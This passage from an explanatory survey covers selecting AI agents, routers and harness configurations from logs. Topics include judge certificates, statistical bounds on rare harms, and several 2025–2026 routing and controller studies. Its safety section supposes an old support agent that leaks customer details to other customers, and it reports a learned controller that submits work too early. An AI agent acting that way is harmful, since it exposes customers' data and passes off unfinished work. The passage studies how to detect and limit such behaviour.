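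With their own procedure and a 10% limit, a small trained judge could decide 30% of runs in a tool-use set and 59% in a set of live web tasks. A much larger reasoning model could decide 70% of the web runs but could not be certified for any of the tool-use runs. No judge worked on one set of code repairs, because success depended on hidden tests whose results never appeared in the run. The guarantee is approximate when there are few tasks, but it held in simulations with as few as 20 tasks and in checks on separate real tasks.

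These certificates limit one kind of error, in which the judge counts a success as a failure. In the web set, such errors could lower an agent's measured success rate by up to 5.9 percentage points (0.585 × 10%), which could reverse a close comparison if they affected one agent more than another. The opposite error, counting a failure as a success, matters more for safety and needs a separate certificate. Gan and colleagues split the data between calibration and testing by task, not by agent, so their checks do not show that a certificate remains valid for a new agent that fails in unfamiliar ways.

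### Why logs cannot rule out rare serious harms

Some failures are so serious that a company needs to know that they are very rare, such as deleting a customer's data. Suppose the candidate completes n independent runs, representative of its future use, without causing such a harm. If its true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

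p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Bounding the rate at 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless runs, and bounding it at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one run causes harm, bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 runs.

A safe agent can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a harm. To have a 90% chance, its rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000.

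Repeated runs on the same tasks provide less information than an equal number of independent runs. If harms cluster by task as strongly as successes did in the terminal set, 520 harmless runs bound the harm rate at about 10%, compared with 0.6% if the runs were independent. The calculation also assumes that the judge detects every harm. If it misses one in five, establishing the bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 37,500 runs with no detected harm.

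Rerunning production conversations can provide enough replies, but the resulting bound applies to the rate of harm per reply in the logged situations. An agent that causes harm in 1 in 10,000 replies and writes 20 replies per conversation would cause harm in about 1 in 500 conversations.

Runs of another agent do not count toward the 30,000, because they bound only that agent's rate of harm, and the candidate may use a command that the other agent never issued. Reweighting the logged runs does not solve this. In the earlier example of a 50-step policy, 30,000 logged runs gave about as much information as three runs of the candidate, and three harmless runs are compatible with a rate of harm as high as 63%. Simulated runs are easy to produce, but a world model trained on a log without the harm has no examples from which to learn when it would occur.

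## Choosing routers and agent configurations from logs

An agent that can write any message is hard to evaluate from a log, but many decisions about agents involve only a few options. A company might choose which of two models answers each ticket, or when the agent should check its work before replying. Its log may contain thousands of examples of each option. The log provides less evidence about a candidate the more it differs from what the company has already run. A router, which picks a model for each request, can choose among models that already appear in the log. There is less evidence about a controller that combines logged steps in a new way, and a newly released model may have no logged runs.

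### Choosing among logged models

People use routers mainly to save money. A router sends easy requests to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large, expensive one. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the average results in a router's log misleading. The large model receives most of the hard requests, so it can look worse overall even if it is better on both easy and hard ones, as in the kidney-stone example.

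Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, train a router on logs of this kind, which contain only one model's answer to each request. They define a model's value on a request as the quality of its answer minus λ times its cost, where λ expresses how much the user cares about cost. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a network that predicts each model's value on a request, and a classifier that predicts which model the old router would have picked.
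2. Combine the two into a doubly robust estimate of every model's value on every logged request.
3. Train the new router to reduce the gap between the highest estimate and the average estimate of the models it picks.

The method requires the old router to have had some chance of sending each kind of request to every model. Among requests with the same recorded features, the router's choice must also be unrelated to how well each model would have done. The method clips extreme probabilities but has no other penalty on rarely used models.

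Tsiourvas and colleagues tested it on SPROUT, a public collection of 44,241 requests with answers from 13 models. They kept one model's answer to each training request and hid the rest. The average values of the resulting routers on test requests were:

| Router | λ = 0 | λ = 500 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the answers | 86.0 | 67.0 | 58.8 |
| Trained on single answers, ignoring the old router's preferences | 66.9 | 54.1 | 39.0 |
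| Separate value prediction for each model, highest one chosen | 83.3 | 63.2 | 54.3 |
| The three-step method | 85.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 |

The three-step method, using one answer per request, came within two points of a router trained on all the answers. A router that simply predicts each model's value separately achieves most of the method's advantage over the uncorrected router.

The simulated log probably had much better coverage than a production log. For each request, Tsiourvas and colleagues picked a model at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its accuracy on that request. If answers are either right or wrong, a model with a right answer was only 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one with a wrong answer. Every model therefore had at least a 3% chance of being picked for every request. If a real router sends every hard ticket to the large model, its log contains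 no small-model answers to those tickets, and the method cannot make up for the missing data.

The simulation also violates one of the method's conditions, because the choice of model depended on whether that model's answer was right, which cannot be fully predicted from the recorded features of a request. If each of the 13 models is right on half of the requests of some type, each will have a success rate of about 72% on that type in the log. This inflates every model's success rate, so their ranking may not change, but it distorts differences in accuracy relative to cost. The good results suggest that the method can still work despite some of this distortion.

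### A budget for the whole conversation

*SeqRoute* (Xu, Zheng and Wang, 2026) considers a router that must make a budget last for a whole session. If the router spends too much on an easy question early on, it may have nothing left for a hard one later. At each turn, it receives 384 numbers that summarise the conversation and one number for the share of the budget that remains. It picks either a model with 8 billion parameters or one with 70 billion, which costs ten times as much per token. The paper describes sessions of up to four turns, although its data average 4.9 choices per session.

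Ordinary logs do not record a budget, so Xu and colleagues replay each session under five invented budgets, from 500 to 8,000 units. They estimate that a turn uses 188 units with the small model and 2,000 with the large one. Suppose a four-turn session used the large model on the second turn and the small model on the others. With a budget of 1,500, the second turn exhausts the budget, the session ends, and the router receives a reward of −5. With a budget of 3,000, the session runs to the end and uses 2,564 units. This method is sound if the budget affects neither the models' answers nor the user's next question. InvEvolve's replay of past demand relies on the same kind of independence assumption.

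Xu and colleagues then train the router with conservative Q-learning. In use, it picks the model with the highest value of Q(s, a) − λ × cost, so an operator can change λ without retraining. They report that SeqRoute lowers costs by 6.0% to 73.5% while maintaining or improving quality, with under 1% of sessions exhausting their budget. These figures come from different settings of λ:

| Router, with a budget of 5,000 | Average cost | Sessions that exhausted the budget | Share of turns using the large model | Return |
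|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the small model | 914 | 0.1% | 0% | −2.94 |
| Large model whenever the remaining budget per turn covers it | 3,837 | 0.1% | 57.4% | −2.94 |
| Imitation of the log | 3,482 | 31.8% | 47.6% | −3.65 |
| SeqRoute, λ = 0 | 3,275 | 24.3% | 39.3% | −3.44 |
| SeqRoute, λ = 0.0001 | 1,400 | 7.2% | 5.6% | −3.10 |
| SeqRoute, λ = 0.0005 | 921 | 0.3% | 0.1% | −2.95 |

The 6.0% saving is relative to imitation, and almost a quarter of sessions still ran out of budget. The 73.5% saving comes from a router that almost never uses the large model. Always using the small model costs slightly less, runs out of budget slightly less often and has a slightly better return.

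The return also seems to be a poor measure of quality. Two routers have the same return of −2.94, although one never uses the large model and the other uses it for most turns. Xu and colleagues add up the scores along the logged path, so the return probably reflects the logged answers rather than those of the model the router picked. Its scale is unclear too. If answers score between 0 and 1 and only one session in a thousand incurs the penalty of 5, the average return cannot be as low as −2.94. Without the penalties for exhausted budgets, SeqRoute's quality at λ = 0 was 0.17 points below that of imitation.

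The data were much richer than a production log, which would contain one answer per turn and a real user's reaction to it. Xu and colleagues started from 10,000 real opening questions and had both models answer at every turn. The small model then wrote the follow-up questions while playing one of 12 characters, such as an impatient beginner, and a reward model scored the answers.

This design also leaves few unfamiliar choices for the conservative penalty to act on. Xu and colleagues argue that the penalty makes the router conserve its budget because the log rarely contains the large model when the budget is low. But each model accounts for half of the logged choices, and the sessions branch to both models at every turn. The log should therefore include many low-budget choices of the large model, with the −5 recorded whenever they exhaust the budget.

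In a single-step version of the loss, two actions with equal logged frequencies end up with this difference in Q:

Q gap = true gap − 2α × (difference between their softmax probabilities)

The action with the higher Q also has the higher softmax probability, so the penalty narrows the gap between the two actions but never reverses it. With α = 5, the value Xu and colleagues use, a true gap of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.05. The penalty therefore acts against whichever model looks better, whether or not it is the expensive one. The λ × cost term outweighs a smaller gap more easily, which may be why a tiny λ almost eliminates use of the large model.

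No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of the penalty, which would require training the same router with α = 0. The comparison with imitation doesn't isolate it, because imitation differs from SeqRoute in its whole objective. When Xu and colleagues removed the budget from the router's input, the share of sessions that exhausted their budget rose from 24.3% to 34.1%. Relabelling reduced that share from 83.3% to 79.4% with a budget of 1,500, but raised it from 18.5% to 24.3% with a budget of 5,000.

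### Recombining logged steps

Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, apply offline learning to the harness, the program that controls what an agent does next, and leave the language model unchanged. Their controller chooses among seven operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise and submit. It bases each choice on the visible state of the run, including tool outputs, earlier failures and the remaining budget.

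The controller learns by weighted imitation. If a logged run has a final score G, all its steps receive the weight

w = exp( (G − average score of logged runs on the same task) / β )

and the controller maximises the weighted log-probability of the logged steps. Comparing runs of the same task prevents easy tasks from dominating. Suppose the log has ten runs of one task. One run included a check and scored 0.9, while the others had no check and scored 0.5. With β = 0.2, the run with the check receives 45% of the total weight, so a controller that sees only this task learns to check in 45% of runs instead of 10%.

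If no logged run had included a check, training would not favour one. Yi and Song acknowledge that the method can strengthen useful patterns in the log but cannot directly learn strategies absent from it. Like implicit Q-learning, it avoids overrating untried steps but can still overrate a step because of one lucky run.

They trained controllers for eight kinds of task, using runs from the original harness and from exploratory variants. The three largest gains were:

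| Task | Original harness | Learned controller | Plain imitation | Mandatory check before submitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 33.7% | 51.9% | 41.9% | 33.8% |
| Database questions | 41.5% | 54.7% | 47.3% | 41.0% |
| Coding | 71.2% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 71.2% |

On the other five tasks, the change ranged from −1.3 to +2.6 points. The learned controller beat plain imitation on all eight tasks, so the weights probably helped, but imitation alone produced almost half of the gain in retail.

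More checking does not fully explain the gain in retail. The learned controller checked before submitting in only 17.2% of retail runs, so even if checking had raised the score from 0 to 1 in all of them, it would account for only 17.2 of the 18.2 points gained. The coding score is harder to interpret because its criteria include testing and checking. Yi and Song replaced the official benchmark scores with their own scoring, which they also used for the training rewards. Each result comes from running 20 held-out tasks nine times each, which is less informative than running 180 separate tasks once.

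A learned choice can also be worse than a fixed one. Ren and Wang (2026), in *AgentPRO*, describe software that makes agents cheaper to run, for example by merging several steps into one model call or reusing data that the agent has already fetched. It has three kinds of optimisation, which rely on the agent's plan, the code it has just written and records of earlier runs. Switching these on and off gives seven configurations. Ren and Wang ran each configuration three times on 115 tasks in simulated apps, then trained a selector to pick a configuration for each task. They tested it on scenarios that they had left out of its training:

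| Choice of configuration | Completed runs, out of 345 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration for all tasks, chosen from training data | 321 | 107,240 |
| Learned selector | 318 | 109,900 |
| Best configuration for each task, chosen in hindsight | 339 | 98,210 |

The selector used 2.47% more tokens than the fixed choice and completed three fewer runs. Every configuration had run on every training task, so poor coverage cannot explain this. The difficulty was predicting which configuration would do best on a new task, and much of the apparent gain from choosing in hindsight is probably luck. In a later experiment, three configurations all completed the same 100 tasks in each of three repetitions. The same configuration used the fewest tokens every time on only seven of those tasks. If the three were equally good and the differences random, this would happen on about 11 tasks.

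Ren and Wang recommend using a strong default and switching only when the expected benefit is clearly large. This resembles the rules for replacing a policy already in use. They also advise predicting which tasks risk long, expensive failures. All three configurations failed one task, but one of them used 1.13 million tokens and another stopped after 141,000.

The selector's baseline, the best single configuration in its training data, was harder to beat than the baselines for the controller in *HARNESSMDP*. Yi and Song compared their controller with the original harness, imitation and mandatory checks. They do not report how well the best exploratory harness would have done by itself.

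### Adopting a new model or harness

A newly released model has no results in the log. Its success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so its lower bound is 0 and a strict lower-bound rule would never select it. Assuming that it behaves like the previous version would raise the bound, but the higher bound would rest on the previous version's results. The log can still provide realistic requests for testing the new model. It can also provide data for training a world model such as ADWM, although ADWM's estimates were far too high.

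Some methods search for better harnesses by running every new candidate. Yi and Song mention AFlow, which searches over workflows, and GEPA, which revises prompts using feedback from their execution. These searches can find a useful step that no earlier agent took. They need an environment where failed runs do no damage, and the runs can be expensive. The winner also needs a fresh test because of the optimizer's curse.

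### When the router changes the conditions

An accurate estimate from a log can become wrong once the new router is in use. Lim, Shan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Lodestar* with a router that chooses which server processes a request, not which model answers it. They trained a network on logs from two existing routing rules to predict how long a user would wait for the first part of an answer. Its predictions were fairly accurate on held-out log entries. When the same network chose the servers, it greatly underestimated the waits and no longer predicted which server would be faster.

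The optimizer's curse probably contributed, because the router picks servers whose waits it underestimates. The router's choices also changed the queues and the data each server held in memory, so it soon faced conditions that the old rules had not produced.

Lim and colleagues' main answer is to retrain their system, Lodestar, after every 1,000 new requests, using the 5,000 most recent ones and up to 5,000 varied older ones. Lodestar needs about five minutes of live traffic to learn a good policy. Across their experiments, the average wait with a strong hand-written rule was 1.41 times as long as with Lodestar. In a test where the workload changed halfway through, leaving out the older requests made the average wait 2.39 times as long.

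As a further safeguard, Lodestar falls back on a hand-written rule when an input lies outside the range of its training data. This check is crude because it tests each feature separately. It could miss a very long request to an almost full server if the training data included both, but never together.

The objection applies less to the quality of answers, which does not normally depend on how many other requests the model receives. Tsiourvas and colleagues explicitly assume that the result of one request is unaffected by the routing of others. That assumption fails for waiting times and for any request limit that users share. Continual retraining also works best when mistakes do little harm and are visible within seconds, as a slow answer is. If nobody notices a wrong refund until weeks later, the router may repeat the mistake many times before it can learn from it.

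### Familiarity and safety

A conservative penalty measures how much data supports a prediction, not how much harm a candidate does. Suppose the support company's old agent sometimes sends one customer's details to another. The company's measure of success, whether the customer writes again within seven days, does not capture this. A new agent has completed a small randomised trial:

| Agent | Runs | Success rate | Lower bound | Runs that leaked details |
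|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.785 | 200 |
| New | 500 | 0.80 | 0.734 | 0 |

The lower-bound rule keeps the old agent because that agent has 20 times as many runs. Yet the leaks alone are strong evidence for the new agent. Its leak rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, while the old agent's is about 2%, so only the new agent would meet a 1% limit.

Putting harm into the same score may not solve the problem. Suppose the company subtracts 10 from the result for every leak. The average is then 0.60 for the old agent and 0.80 for the new one. But each result can now range from −10 to 1, so the Hoeffding margins become 11 times as wide. The lower bounds are 0.44 for the old agent and 0.07 for the new one, so the company still keeps the old agent, which leaks. A separate limit on the leak rate avoids this, because a large penalty for leaks no longer widens the margin on success.

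*HARNESSMDP* reports a milder case of an unwanted habit that barely shows in the main score. On research tasks, the learned controller's rate of submitting work too early was 25 percentage points higher than the original harness's, but the average score fell by only 0.3 points. Yi and Song found the change because they counted early submissions separately, though the count depended heavily on their threshold for "early".

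One reasonable argument for trusting the familiar agent is that its common harms have had 10,000 chances to appear, while the new agent's 500 clean runs cannot rule out a worse fault that occurs once in 2,000 runs. This argument holds only if someone has checked the old agent's runs for harm. The old agent must also meet the same limit as the new one. Otherwise, a rule that keeps the current policy whenever a candidate fails will keep the old agent even if it is harmful. If neither agent passes, the company could send the affected tickets to people.

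### What a log must contain

A log can justify choosing an agent only if it contains results for that agent, or for the parts it recombines, in each kind of situation the agent will face. Adding a little randomness to the old router can provide these results. Suppose the company handles 16,000 easy and 4,000 hard tickets, and the router sends a random 5% of each kind to the model it would not normally use. This gives 200 runs of the small model on hard tickets and 800 runs of the large model on easy ones. With Hoeffding margins for all four average success rates, the company can usually confirm a difference of 20 percentage points between the models on hard tickets, but not a difference of 5 points on easy tickets.

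Each log entry needs to include the information the old router used and the probability of its choice. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to correct for bias in a router's choices. The problem recurs at every step of an agent's run because earlier choices affect both later situations and later choices. If the old router may have used unrecorded information, a sensitivity analysis can calculate how strong the influence of that information would have to be to reverse the decision.

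The recorded result must measure what the company cares about. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an automated judge that favours long answers. Without any reliable human ratings, judging more answers makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased. Serious harms need their own field, and someone must check for them in the runs of every agent being compared. Costs should include failed runs and repairs, since a few long failures can determine which configuration is cheaper.

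The log must also identify the exact model version, prompt, tools and controlling program behind each run. Otherwise an average may combine results from several different agents. The users, the workload and the limits on the system should resemble those the chosen agent will face, including any changes the agent itself will cause. Finally, the company needs to set aside all the data from some tasks or customers until it has picked a candidate.
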